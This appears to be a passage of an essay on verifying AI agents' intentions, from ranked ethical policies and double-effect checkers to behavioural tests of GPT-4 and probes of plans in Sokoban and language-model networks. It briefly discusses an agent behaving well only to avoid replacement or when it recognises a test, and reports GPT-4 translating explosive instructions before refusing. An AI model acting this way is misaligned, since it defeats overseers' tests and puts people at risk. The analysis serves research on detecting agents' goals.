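The best-known use of this method in machine ethics concerns an unmanned aircraft. In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) built an agent that selects plans according to an ethical policy, and verified that it chooses "to the best of its beliefs, the most ethical available plan". The policy consists of principles, such as "do not harm people", ranked by how bad it is to violate them.

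*Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, an earlier paper on the approach by Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, describes how the selection works. The aircraft's normal plans follow the Rules of the Air, and the programmers assume that these are ethical. The policy matters only when no normal plan applies or the one in use isn't working. The agent then requests new plans from a separate planner, which labels each plan with the concerns it might violate.

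In one scenario, the aircraft is low on fuel and can't find a safe landing site. A higher rank means a worse violation.

| Plan | Concerns at risk, with their ranks |
| --- | --- |
| Land in a field with power lines | Critical infrastructure (4), objects on the ground (3), low-flying rule (2), own aircraft (1) |
| Land in a field with people | People (5), low-flying rule (2) |
| Land on an empty public road | Critical infrastructure (4), low-flying rule (2) |

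The agent compares the worst violations first. Landing among people has a violation of rank 5, so it is worse than both other options. The power lines and the road tie at rank 4, but only the power lines add a violation at the next rank down, so the agent lands on the road.

Under this ordering, no number of lesser violations can outweigh a single worse one. The agent also ignores the degree of a violation, so a slight risk to one person counts the same as near-certain death for fifty.

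The ranks also have to be right. In another scenario, the aircraft's brakes fail on the runway, and it turns left into runway lights to avoid a member of staff on its right and a manned aircraft ahead. The published code for this scenario lists the ranks in the reverse order from the text, presumably by mistake. An agent that applied the paper's definition to those numbers would continue straight towards the manned aircraft. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, warns that a typo could reverse a different robot's priorities in the same way.

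The earlier paper verified the agent in a scenario where another aircraft approaches head on. The agent turns right, as the Rules of the Air require, but the intruder keeps coming. The planner offers three more plans: turn left, make an emergency landing or return to base. AJPF let the intruder appear or disappear at any point, so it covered every order in which plans could succeed or fail. For each of the four concerns, AJPF confirmed that if the chosen plan violates the concern, every untried alternative violates that concern or another at least as serious. Each check covered 54 states and took 21 to 25 seconds.

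Verifying these properties shows that the program applies its ranking correctly, but not that the ranking is good. To check the ranking itself, Dennis and Fisher describe using a landing scenario where the right answer was known. They gave the agent every combination of four landing sites and confirmed, for instance, that it would land on a public road only if no empty field was available.

The programmers wrote a stand-in planner by hand for each scenario, so the experiments didn't test whether a real planner would label its plans correctly. Nallur objects that the method assumes a single context that someone has foreseen. The earlier paper does assume that the designer knows every context and that the aircraft is in only one at a time. Nallur also says the method assumes that only one plan could apply, which seems mistaken, since the ranking exists to choose between several.

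### Lindner and colleagues' criticism

Lindner and colleagues argue that this approach seems deontological but judges plans by their ultimate consequences. They also point out that it doesn't distinguish causing harm from causing harm as a means to an end.

The hospital case supports them. If the policy contained the concern "do not wake patients", the planner would attach it to the plans in A, B and C, because patients wake in all three. The plans would then violate the same concern at the same rank, so the agent would consider them equally ethical.

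The policy could also include a higher-ranked concern, "do not use patients' waking as a means". But the planner would then need something like the deletion test to identify which plans violate it. The ranking can give instrumental harm extra weight once another program has identified it.

### The smart home's list of intentions

The smart home ran a double-effect checker built in the same framework as AJPF. It refused to evacuate because its lights were both a bad effect and a means. The specification shows how the checker represented intentions and causes.

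Dennis and Fisher's model consists of actions, background facts and consequences, each with a number for its value. Each consequence also has a "mechanism", such as the rule that people can see if it is daylight or the lights are on. To test whether one thing caused another, the checker switches off the first and its mechanism, then recalculates the rest.

The programmers also listed the intended consequences of each action. For attempting an evacuation, the intended consequence is that people leave the house, and for switching on the lights, it is that the lights are on.

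The checker requires every intended consequence on this list to have a value of at least 0, but "lights on" is worth −1. It also requires at least one of them to be good, but the list omits safety, which is worth 10, and the model gives no value to people leaving the house. Taken literally, the published model therefore fails three of the five conditions, although Dennis and Fisher discuss only the one about means. They call the published model a simplified version, so the full one may have avoided the other two failures.

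Their preferred repair is to count the use of electricity as a side effect. This would fix the problem with means and the bad intended consequence, but someone would still have to add safety to the list of intentions. In Lindner and colleagues' planner, the goal determines what the agent intends as an end, so nobody has to keep a separate list of intentions consistent with it.

The developers missed the fault because they didn't fully understand the conditions they were implementing. They presumably found it when they tried to verify that the home always evacuates in a fire. A resident could have suggested that property, because it involves only a fire and a decision, not intentions or means.

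### Reasons as default rules

In these systems, people fix the moral rules before the agent starts work. In *Acting for the Right Reasons*, Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024) instead propose an agent that learns its rules from corrections, each given with a reason.

Their example is a robot that has to carry a package over a narrow bridge. People wander about and sometimes fall into the water, where they drown unless the robot pulls them out. If the robot moves onto a square of the bridge where someone is standing, it pushes them into the water. The robot learns by reinforcement learning, with rewards for fast delivery.

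Its moral reasons are default rules, which hold unless something overrides them. This follows a logic of reasons by the philosopher John Horty. Each rule leads from a fact to a type of action:

- If someone is on the bridge, wait.
- If someone is drowning, rescue them.

A rule is triggered when its fact holds. If the rules for rescuing and waiting are both triggered and the robot can't obey both, it needs a priority between them. If rescuing has priority, the robot is obliged only to rescue. If the robot has no priority yet, either rule is acceptable by itself, so it picks one at random.

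The chosen obligations then produce a shield. For each type of action, the robot has a list of the moves that could begin it. The shield permits only moves that are on the list for every current obligation. If the robot has chosen the obligation to wait, it may move left, right or up, pull someone out or stay where it is, but it may not move down towards the bridge. The learned policy then chooses among the permitted moves.

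Suppose the robot waits while someone drowns. A "moral judge", who may be a person or another program, tells the robot that it should have rescued someone because they were drowning. The robot adds this rule if it doesn't already have it and ranks it above every rule it was following at the time, so next time it goes to the rescue.

Ranking the new rule above every rule in use may be too sweeping. If the robot was also following a rule to stay off a flooded path, that rule drops below rescue too, even if the two didn't conflict. Corrections could also contradict each other. One judge might rank rescue above waiting and another might rank it below, which would leave the robot with no consistent order. Baum and colleagues leave inconsistent feedback to future work and plan to start with an automated judge that avoids it.

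They hadn't yet tested the design. In a master's thesis, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Dargasz (2025) presents a first implementation and tests it on simulated bridges. The implementation treats not pushing people off the bridge as a constraint, which a shield can enforce by blocking moves. Rescuing someone is a task that takes a series of well-chosen moves, so the robot has a separate network trained to do it.

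Dargasz reports that the robot learned its reasons from feedback and kept to the resulting obligations. The judge giving feedback in these tests was a program with fixed rules, so the tests don't show how the method would cope with real people's corrections. Dargasz also discusses how the framework neglects consequences and their probabilities. The rule "If someone is on the bridge, wait" has the same force whether a collision is nearly certain or very unlikely.

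### Acting for a reason or keeping within it

Baum and colleagues call an action externally justified if the reasons that actually exist support it, and internally justified if the reasons the agent has support it. An action can be justified in either way without the agent acting *for* those reasons. Gibbard's tyrant, for instance, may know of an excellent reason for mercy and still show mercy for the publicity.

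With a shield, different parts of the behaviour can have different explanations. Suppose the robot stays still in front of an occupied bridge. Its rule about people on the bridge explains why it didn't go forward, and the rewards it learned from explain why it stayed still instead of moving left. If the robot would have stayed there under its policy alone, perhaps because the package was due on the near shore, the rule made no difference to what it did.

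One can test this by deleting the rule and running the robot again, much as the deletion test removes an effect from a plan. If the robot now walks onto the bridge, the rule was keeping it off. But this would also show that the learned policy itself contains no reason to stay off. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's coin-collecting agent, for example, mostly broke its obligation once they removed the shield.

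The whole robot, including its shield, responds to reasons in a way that its learned policy doesn't. I think it is fair to call the policy confined. The rescue network is harder to classify. When someone falls into the water, the robot puts its delivery aside because someone is drowning, and pursues the rescue until it is done. That is closer to acting for a reason than avoiding a forbidden move is, although the network learned from a reward for rescues.

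In the hospital, a judge could teach the robot the rule "if patients are asleep and the door has no sensor, keep quiet". The rule would stop the robot in A and permit the one in B. It would also permit the robot in C, because its conditions cover only facts about the ward, and that robot's wish to wake people is part of its learned values. The robot in C would obey the rule and still sound its horn at every door where the shield allowed it.

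### Proofs about decisions and facts about the ward

To verify a BDI agent, Dennis and colleagues (2018) replace the ordinary safety property □ ¬bad, "nothing bad ever happens", with □ B ¬bad, which concerns only what the agent believes. They aim to show that the agent never deliberately chooses something it believes to be unsafe, and they are explicit that this guarantee covers the agent's decisions and not their effects in the world.

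In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) simulated a robot on a five-by-five grid that can stop people from falling into a hole by moving into their path. They verified that, for each person, if the robot believes that the person is in danger and that it has a safe path to them, it never comes to believe that they have fallen in. This property concerns the robot's beliefs and is narrower than a guarantee that nobody ever falls in, which they couldn't verify because the hole is sometimes between the robot and the person.

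In the physical experiments that inspired this simulation, small robots played the people. The rescuer always saved the "human" when just one was in danger, but when two were, it saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in only 9%.

A guarantee about beliefs can also be too easy to satisfy. In the aircraft program, the agent believes that all is well unless it believes the brakes have failed, so it would go on believing this if the brake sensor broke. Similarly, a deaf hospital robot would never believe it had woken anyone. A developer who verifies a rule about beliefs should also check that the agent forms the relevant belief when it ought to.

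Many of those beliefs now come from learned components. In *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022) recommend that a BDI agent make the high-level decisions and that machine learning handle narrower functions, such as classifying camera images. AJPF can then check the decision-making code, but the result doesn't cover the classifier.

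Suppose AJPF has verified that the hospital robot intends to sound its horn only when it believes the door has a sensor. If the robot meets 200 doors without sensors in a year, and its camera software wrongly reports a sensor at 5% of them, it could wake the ward ten times while still following the verified rule.

To reach a conclusion about the ward, the hospital must also assume that if the robot believes there is a sensor, there is one. Dennis and colleagues recommend stating such assumptions explicitly and combining them with the verified result by ordinary logic. The hospital can test this assumption at each door, or avoid the problem by giving the robot a list of sensors from the building plans.

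Adding premises will not help if the learned component makes the decision itself. A trained network that chooses when to sound the horn may have no stored goals or selected plans for AJPF's operators to refer to.

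## Finding out what a learned policy intends

Suppose the hospital's robot learned its job by reinforcement learning, without anyone writing its plans. The developers rewarded it for deliveries and adjusted the numerical weights of a neural network until the robot earned a high reward. The finished network gives an action for every state, so it is a policy, but none of its weights is labelled "goal" or "plan". The developers know what they rewarded, but the robot may have learned to pursue something else that usually went along with the reward.

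A tester who wants to know whether this robot intends to wake patients can watch what it does, change its surroundings and see how it responds, or look inside its network for signs of a plan.

### Many goals fit one policy

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines what an observer can infer about an agent's goals from its policy. Armstrong and Mindermann were thinking of machines that learn human preferences by watching people, but their argument applies to any agent. To make the task as easy as possible, they assume the observer knows the entire policy and exactly how the environment works.

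An agent can be modeled as a reward function and a planner. The reward function R gives a number for each action in each state and represents what the agent wants. The planner p takes a reward function and returns a policy, so it represents how the agent gets from what it wants to what it does, including any mistakes. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the observed policy π if p(R) = π.

Their first theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. They prove this by choosing a planner that returns the policy whatever reward function it receives. An observer who knows the policy therefore can't rule out any reward function without also knowing something about the planner.

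Take the robot from version B, which sounds its horn at shut doors and is quiet everywhere else. All of these pairs fit its policy:

- a competent planner with a reward for open doors;
- a planner that ignores its reward and always returns this policy, with a reward of 0 for everything;
- a "greedy" planner that considers only the immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever action the policy takes and 0 for any other;
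- a planner that always pursues the reverse of its reward, with a reward for shut doors;
- a planner that thinks of using the horn only at shut doors, with a reward for waking patients.

The fourth pair is an example of a general result. If (p, R) fits a policy, so does (−p, −R), because the planner −p reverses the sign of its reward before doing what p would do, and the two minus signs cancel out.

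Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest pair doesn't help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the pair. Any compatible pair contains enough information to produce the policy, and a few lines of code turn the policy into the second or third pair above, so those pairs are close to the shortest possible. Reversing both signs also adds hardly any length to the program. An accurate account of a person's values and biases would probably be longer, because it would have to include details such as how much an irrelevant number affects what they will pay for chocolate.

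This last step is a conjecture, and the argument assumes a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which the right answer is the shortest program. For a simple robot that plans well, the sensible pair may be about as short as the silly ones. Even then, the observer couldn't use simplicity to choose between them.

### Assumptions that restore an answer

Some ambiguity about an agent's goals is harmless or can be resolved. Doubling every reward doesn't change what an agent prefers. If we know an agent is optimal, several reward functions may fit its behavior in one environment, but observing it in others can narrow them down. For instance, the robots in B and C act alike at shut doors but differently at open ones.

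Amin and Singh showed that experiments of this kind can in principle identify an agent's goal. Their result assumes that the agent observes everything relevant, maximises its utility perfectly and generalises perfectly to new environments, and that the experimenter can design those environments freely. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), who discuss the result in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, think these assumptions are unlikely to hold for agents based on language models.

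If the planner is unknown, observing a policy in more environments may not reveal what it intends. A robot that sounds its horn at an open door might want to wake people, or it might have failed to notice that the door was open. Choosing between these explanations requires an assumption about the planner or the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a "normative assumption" because no amount of observation can supply it. People constantly make such assumptions about each other, and they can agree about what someone wants because they often make the same ones.

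Machine learning researchers often assume that an agent usually chooses better actions and makes its mistakes at random. This describes people poorly, because their mistakes are often systematic. It may describe a robot better, and a tester can check the robot's competence separately. If the robot reliably stops at shut doors and drives through open ones when its horn is disconnected, it can evidently tell them apart, so failing to notice that a door is open becomes a poor explanation for using the horn there.

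### Guaranteeing the outcome under another action

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention by comparing an action with its alternatives. An agent intended to cause an outcome with its action if another action would become just as good for the agent once it was guaranteed to cause the same outcome.

In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If he would get the money without a fire, he would have no reason to start one, so he intended to get the money. If Alice's car would be destroyed anyway, he would still want the fire, so he didn't intend to destroy her car.

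To apply this to the hospital, let an open door be worth 3 and a woken ward −1 to the robot itself. (In the checks on explicit plans, these numbers were the moral values that the engineers assigned.) Sounding the horn is worth 3 − 1 = 2. Waiting leaves the door shut and the ward asleep, so it is worth 0. Now suppose that waiting also woke the ward:

- In A, the patients would call a nurse, who would open the door. Waiting would be worth 3 − 1 = 2, as much as sounding the horn, so the robot intended to wake the ward.
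- In B, the patients' waking does nothing to the door, so waiting would be worth −1. The robot did not intend to wake the ward.

Lindner and colleagues' deletion test gives the same verdicts, but it removes the waking from the robot's plan, whereas Ward and colleagues' test adds the waking to an alternative. This difference matters when the horn wakes two wards and the patients in either one would call the nurse. The deletion test cleared that robot because removing one waking left the other. Under Ward and colleagues' test, sounding the horn is worth 3 − 2 = 1. If waiting woke only the first ward, the nurse would come and waiting would be worth 3 − 1 = 2. The robot therefore intended to wake the first ward and, by the same calculation, the second.

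The definition doesn't solve the problem of closeness. If the model again lists the patients' lost sleep separately from their waking, guaranteeing only the lost sleep would not bring a nurse. Waiting would therefore be worth −1, and the lost sleep would still count as unintended.

### Several reasons for one action

The simple definition fails when an agent needs more than one reason to act. In another of Ward and colleagues' examples, Alice gives to charity because she wants to help people, impress her friends and reduce her taxes, and she wouldn't give for any one of these reasons alone. She would still give if just one of the benefits were guaranteed, so the simple definition implies that she intended none of them.

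Under the refined definition, an agent intends an outcome if that outcome belongs to a set of outcomes that, once guaranteed, makes another action just as good. No smaller set within it can do the same, which excludes side effects such as the charity's newsletter that Alice now receives.

The robot in C needs this refinement. Suppose a woken ward is worth 1 to it, so that sounding the horn is worth 3 + 1 = 4. The table gives the value of each option to each robot.

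| Option | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sound the horn | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait, with the ward guaranteed awake | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Wait, with the door guaranteed open | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Wait, with both guaranteed | 2 | 2 | 4 |

In C, waiting is still worse than the horn if only one outcome is guaranteed, but as good as the horn if both are. The robot therefore intended both. In B, guaranteeing both also makes waiting as good as the horn, but guaranteeing the open door is enough, so the smallest set of outcomes that does this doesn't include the waking.

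### Nights when the ward wakes anyway

An agent can also intend an outcome in some circumstances and not in others. Suppose a fire alarm sometimes wakes the ward, whatever the robot does. On those nights, the robot in A doesn't intentionally wake anyone, even if it sounds its horn as usual.

Ward and colleagues call each way that the chance events could turn out a "setting". Their full definition compares the agent's policy π with an alternative policy π̂ and guarantees the outcomes only in chosen settings. The condition is:

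expected utility of π ≤ expected utility of π̂ when the chosen outcomes, in the chosen settings, are as π would have made them.

The chosen sets of outcomes and settings must both be as small as possible. On a night when the alarm wakes the ward anyway, guaranteeing that the ward wakes changes nothing, so that night is left out of the set of settings.

Whether an agent intends an outcome depends on what it believes. Ward and colleagues use an example from philosophy in which Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of his car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he didn't intend to kill him by running over the pedestrian, because he didn't know who it was. Similarly, a robot that sounds its horn because it wrongly believes a door has a sensor doesn't intend to wake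 the ward.

### Repairing an earlier definition

This definition builds on *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018). The paper first defines intending to affect a variable, using the same test of fixing the variable and checking whether another action becomes at least as good. This test can't identify which value the agent was aiming for. For example, a surgeon who performs a risky lung operation intends to affect whether the patient lives, but doesn't intend the patient's death if the operation fails.

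To exclude the death, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner require the intended value to be the best one the action could produce. Ward and colleagues find two faults in this requirement, using the example of an algorithm that recommends videos. The algorithm gains utility when a user watches, and gains the most if the user falls asleep with the app running, which it can't influence. Under the earlier definition, the only viewing the algorithm intends is what happens when the user falls asleep, because that is the best possible outcome, so it doesn't intend the ordinary viewing that it chose the videos to produce.

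The newer definition reverses both verdicts. It excludes the setting where the user is asleep, because fixing the outcome there makes no difference, and includes the ordinary viewing, because the algorithm chose the videos to cause it. Ward and colleagues prove more generally that an agent can intentionally cause only what its decision actually causes in its own model of the world.

Both definitions require someone to decide which alternatives to compare the action with. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine Daniel, a philanthropist who can fund one of two programmes. The first supports 5 schools and 4 clinics, and the second 2 schools and 5 clinics. Each school or clinic is worth 1 to him, and either programme costs 1 in overheads, so the first is worth 8 and the second 6, and he chooses the first.

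If he could have the 5 schools anyway, the second programme would be worth 5 + 5 − 1 = 9. Compared with that alternative, the schools alone explain his choice, and it seems he never intended to support the clinics. Compared with doing nothing, neither the schools nor the clinics alone explain his choice, so he intended both. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner prefer the second answer and suggest using a natural default, such as doing nothing, although they add other alternatives in some cases. A tester who can choose the alternatives freely has some control over the verdict.

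### Inferring intention from behaviour

Nobody can read a trained network's utilities and beliefs directly, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural definition, which a tester can apply without knowing the agent's utilities. Under this definition, the agent intended an outcome if it changes its policy when the outcome is guaranteed. As before, the definition uses the smallest possible sets of outcomes and settings.

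In the hospital, the tester could wake a ward of volunteers before the robot arrives at the shut door. The robot in A should now wait for the nurse, while the robots in B and C should still sound their horns. If the tester opens the door and lets the volunteers sleep, the robot in B should drive through quietly and the robot in C should still sound its horn. If the volunteers are awake and the door is open, the robot in C should be quiet as well.

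The two definitions agree if the agent meets two conditions. It must be "robustly optimal", meaning that it adopts a policy that maximises its expected utility however the tester changes the environment. It must also choose its usual policy over the alternative only when the usual policy is strictly better.

The robot in A shows why the second condition is needed. Once the ward is awake, waiting and sounding the horn are both worth 2. If the robot keeps sounding its horn because it has no reason to change, the tester will wrongly conclude that it never meant to wake anyone.

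This method avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's result by making a demanding assumption about the planner, robust optimality. For example, a robot may keep using its horn simply because it never met a woken ward in training and doesn't know what to do. Under the definition, any system that adapts to changes, however simple, may also count as having intentions. Ward and colleagues think the definition is more appropriate the better the system can be modelled as maximising utility.

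The agent also has to know that the outcome is guaranteed before it can respond to that, and it mustn't recognise the test. Arghal and colleagues point out that a system with the wrong goals might behave well when that serves those goals. The robot in C could stay quiet at an open door if it knew that the hospital would replace it for making a noise.

### Tests on a video game agent and GPT-4

Ward and colleagues first apply the behavioural definition to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to collect a coin while avoiding obstacles. The coin is normally at the right-hand end of the level. In experiments by Langosco and colleagues and by Shah and colleagues, agents trained on such levels learned to run to the end and ignored the coin when it was somewhere else. Agents trained with coins in varied places went to the coin.

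When the experimenters put a coin directly in front of the first kind of agent, it kept running to the end. Its policy didn't change even though it was guaranteed to get the coin, so Ward and colleagues conclude that it hadn't intended to get it. The second kind of agent did change its policy, so they conclude that it had intended to get the coin.

They acknowledge that they didn't check every set of outcomes that includes the coin, which would be infeasible. The result for the first agent shows only that the coin was not a sufficient reason. An agent that wanted both the coin and the end of the level would also have kept running, just as the robot in C still uses its horn when the ward is already awake. The agent's indifference to coins in other places makes it unlikely that it wanted both, but the single test doesn't rule that out.

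They then tried the definition on GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023. They gave it a prompt, added words that guaranteed some outcome, and checked whether the meaning of its reply changed.

| Situation | Added guarantee | Change in GPT-4's reply | Conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A user having a suspected heart attack asks about chewing aspirin | An ambulance is on its way | Recommends aspirin instead of only urging the user to call for help | It intended the user to get help |
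| GPT-4 has to make the user say "banana" | The user says "banana" | Stops hinting at the fruit | It intended the user to say it |
| The same task | The user says "apple" | None; it keeps hinting at bananas | It didn't intend the user to say "apple" |
| The user will say "banana" only after saying "monkey" | The user says "monkey" | Moves on from "monkey" to "banana" | It intended "monkey" as a means |

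The last test is the closest to the hospital case because it identifies a means as well as a goal. However, the experimenters had given GPT-4 the goal and told it which word had to come first. The test shows that the definition can recover a goal and a means that the experimenters supplied. This is a sensible first check, but it is easier than discovering an unknown goal. The tests also use individual exchanges, so they don't show how often GPT-4 would respond the same way.

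Another demonstration went wrong. A user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did so. When the user added that they already knew how to make C-4, GPT-4 refused. Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives.

Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised the instructions as being about C-4 until the user named it, in which case it was like Louis and the pedestrian. Or it may have recognised them all along, but the explicit mention led it to weigh avoiding harm above being helpful. In that case, teaching the user might have been intentional.

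Either way, the added sentence both guaranteed an outcome and named the explosive. A control could separate the two by having the user name C-4 but say that they don't know how to make it. If GPT-4 still refused, the name rather than the guarantee would explain the change. The hospital's tester would need a similar control, because waking the ward also turns on lights and makes noise, either of which might affect the robot.

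### Raising the cost of helping

Another behavioural test measures how much an agent will give up to do something. Mao, Reinecke and colleagues (2023), in *Doing the right thing for the right reason*, give the example of a person who volunteers for a charity to impress a date. If the date leaves or the shifts get longer, someone who cares about the charity should carry on longer than someone who doesn't. They propose two criteria for saying that one agent acts more morally than another: it is less sensitive to how much it must give up for a moral act, and it still responds sensibly to how much it must give up for a morally neutral one.

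They tested this with simulated agents that gather fruit. A tall agent can pick fruit from trees and shrubs and eat all of it, but can't tell the colours apart. A short agent can digest only yellow fruit and can't reach the trees. Helping took three steps: the short agent tried and failed to pick a yellow fruit, the tall agent picked and dropped it, and the short agent ate it.

The experimenters varied how much the tall agent had to give up to help by putting a desert between the yellow fruit and the red fruit. The wider the desert, the longer the agent had to travel without eating. In training, the desert's size was 0 or an odd number up to 15. In testing, it was an even number from 0 to 20, so the agents had to adapt to distances they hadn't encountered, including some longer than any in training.

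They trained three tall agents, each with a different penalty for being better off than its short partner. Each agent's reward was the value of the fruit it ate minus β times the amount by which its recent rewards exceeded its partner's. If the tall agent's recent rewards were 10 and the short agent's were 2, the penalty would be 6 for β = 0.75, 4 for β = 0.5 and 2 for β = 0.25.

The agent with the highest β consistently helped more than the middle one as the desert grew, and the agent with the lowest β stopped helping once there was a cost. This fits the first criterion. Mao and colleagues didn't test the second because the experiment included no morally neutral act. They say they therefore "cannot conclude anything yet about the moral cognition of the agents tested". An agent that keeps crossing the desert may just be inflexible, and they doubt that their agents would behave differently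 if the short agent weren't there.

Even with that control, the motive would be hard to identify. The penalty made the tall agent averse to being ahead, which isn't quite the same as caring about its partner. The agent could also have reduced the gap by eating less.

In the hospital, a cost test would measure how strongly a robot is motivated to use its horn, but not why. If the tester penalizes each blast, the robots in A and B both stop when the penalty exceeds 2, because the horn is worth 2 to each, although waking the ward is a means in one case and a side effect in the other. The robot in C stops when the penalty exceeds 4, but a robot like B that valued an open door at 5 would also stop there, since 5 − 1 = 4. To tell these robots apart, the tester has to guarantee or remove particular outcomes, as sending the volunteer's date home does.

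### Plans inside Sokoban-playing networks

Researchers could look inside the network to find out what an agent expects to happen, without waiting for the right test case. Some of the best evidence that learned policies can contain plans comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable, and a good player has to think ahead.

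In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that had learned Sokoban by trial and error, without a built-in model of the game. They count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts.

The experimenters used linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a fact from a network's internal activity. For each square of the board, one probe predicted whether the agent would later step onto it and from which direction. Another predicted whether the agent would push a box off that square and which way. These probes did far better than probes that saw only the board, so the network itself apparently contained much of this information. Together, the predictions traced routes from boxes to targets. In some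 cases, the agent seemed to start on an obvious route, find that it was blocked and switch to a longer one. Its plans also became more accurate when the experimenters made it stand still for five steps before moving.

A probe can detect information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also edited the plans. They designed levels with a short route and a long route, then changed the network's activity to represent the long one. The agent took the long route itself in 90% to 99% of attempts, depending on the layer they edited. It pushed a box along the long route in 56% to 81%. Edits of similar size from randomly initialised probes succeeded in about 28% to 34% of attempts for the agent's route and 4% to 32% for the box's.

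In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that they could read the plans of another network with the same design without using probes. The network stores its activity in 96 grids, or "channels", that match the layout of the board. In some channels, high activity at a square means that a box there will later move in a particular direction.

Erasing the stored contents of the 59 channels that seemed to hold plans reduced the agent's success rate in solving puzzles by 57.6%. Erasing 37 randomly chosen plan channels reduced it by 41.3%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 other channels. Editing the channels for boxes changed the agent's next action in 86.3% of cases.

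They also worked out part of how the network builds a plan. It extends routes one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Walls produce negative activity that travels back along a route and removes it. The weights that extend a route encode how each move changes a position, so they are part of a model of the game that the network learned for itself. Taufeeque and colleagues found similar structures in four other networks they trained separately.

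Sokoban is unusually convenient to study because the network's internal layout matches the board and the researchers could guess which facts a plan would need. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in one other game and in a different kind of network, but they say it remains an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

### Goals and beliefs in a language model

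Arghal and colleagues combined behavioural tests with probes on GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model from OpenAI. The model had to reach a goal square in a grid written out as text. In one test, it needed a key to open a locked door that blocked the way. It collected the key and reached the goal in every run.

They then removed the door, which made the key useless. If the agent had wanted the key only as a means, it should have ignored it, but it still picked up the key in 17% of runs. When it made a suboptimal move, it moved towards the key 75% of the time. In grids with two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, the agent took the key in about 67% of runs.

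The agent may have had a weak goal of collecting keys. Arghal and colleagues suggest instead that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games and didn't always suppress the association. Both explanations predict the same behaviour here, so choosing between them again requires an assumption about how the agent turns goals into actions.

Probes can help when an agent's poor performance might come from false beliefs. Arghal and colleagues used a probe to recover a rough map of the grid from the network's activity, classifying around 70% of squares correctly. On average, about 58% of the agent's mistaken moves would have been optimal if this map had been accurate. Some of these matches may be luck, as there are only four possible moves, but they suggest that the agent was often heading for the right goal with a wrong idea of where things were.

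Probes recovered much less of the agent's plan. After the model reasoned in writing, a probe correctly predicted its next move 66.5% of the time. The best probe got the first five moves right in only 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for random guessing.

Editing the network was less successful than in Sokoban. Changing its activity at a single layer did not affect the agent's behaviour in preliminary experiments, and edits worked only if they covered every layer at once at certain points in the text. Arghal and colleagues therefore leave open whether the decoded maps and plans cause the agent's behaviour.

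### From a decoded plan to a means

None of these studies tested whether a harm was a means. In Sokoban, a tester could probably do this with existing methods. Suppose one square were a flower bed and pushing a box across it counted as a harm. The tester could decode the planned moves and apply the deletion test to them, because the game's rules and goal are known.

A trained hospital robot would plan to sound the horn in A, B and C, so decoding its planned action wouldn't distinguish the three cases. The tester would have to find out what the robot expects will open the door by locating the part of the network that predicts the effects of waking the ward, much as Taufeeque and colleagues found the weights that predict the effects of a move.

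Alternatively, the tester could run a kind of deletion test inside the network by finding the activity that represents "the ward will wake up", changing it to represent a ward that stays asleep, and seeing whether the robot still chooses the horn. The robot in A should stop choosing it, because it would no longer expect a nurse, while the robot in B should carry on. This would work only if the edit changed nothing but that expectation, and the experiments on GPT-OSS-20B suggest that such precise edits may be difficult in a language model.

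The robot in C would also carry on, because one of its goals is still to get the door open. To detect its other goal, the tester would have to repeat the experiment at a door that is already open, where the robot's only reason to sound its horn would be to wake the ward.

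## Writing rules over stated reasons and testing whether the reasons are faithful

Suppose a language model runs the delivery robot. It receives a written briefing about the ward and the door, writes out its reasoning, chooses an action and adds a line to its log. The hospital can't look up the robot's goals as it could with a hand-written agent program, and decoding a plan from a language model's network is still difficult. But the hospital can read the robot's reasoning, so it could write moral rules that apply to that reasoning.

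### Three forms of rule

A rule over stated reasons can require the robot to weigh something, or forbid it from counting something as a reason or using a harm as a step in its plan.

| Form | Rule for the robot | Question for the grader |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A consideration it must weigh | Before using the horn, consider whether patients are asleep and whether the medicine can wait | Does the reasoning use both facts to reach the decision? |
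| A reason that may not count | Don't favour private wards over public ones | Does the type of ward count for or against the horn anywhere in the reasoning? |
| A harm that may not be a step | Don't get a door open by waking patients | Does the account of how the door will open depend on patients waking up? |

The grader could be a nurse with a checklist or a second language model given the same questions. Either should quote the passage that supports each answer so that someone else can check it.

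A keyword search can't show whether the robot took a consideration into account or only mentioned it. "Patients are asleep. Sounding horn" mentions a consideration without weighing it, and "This is a private ward, but that makes no difference" mentions the type of ward without counting it. For the rule about harm, the grader can cross out everything about patients waking up and check whether the rest still explains how the door opens. This leaves no explanation in "The patients will call a nurse, who will open the door", but "The sensor will open the door, though the patients may wake up" still explains that the sensor opens it.

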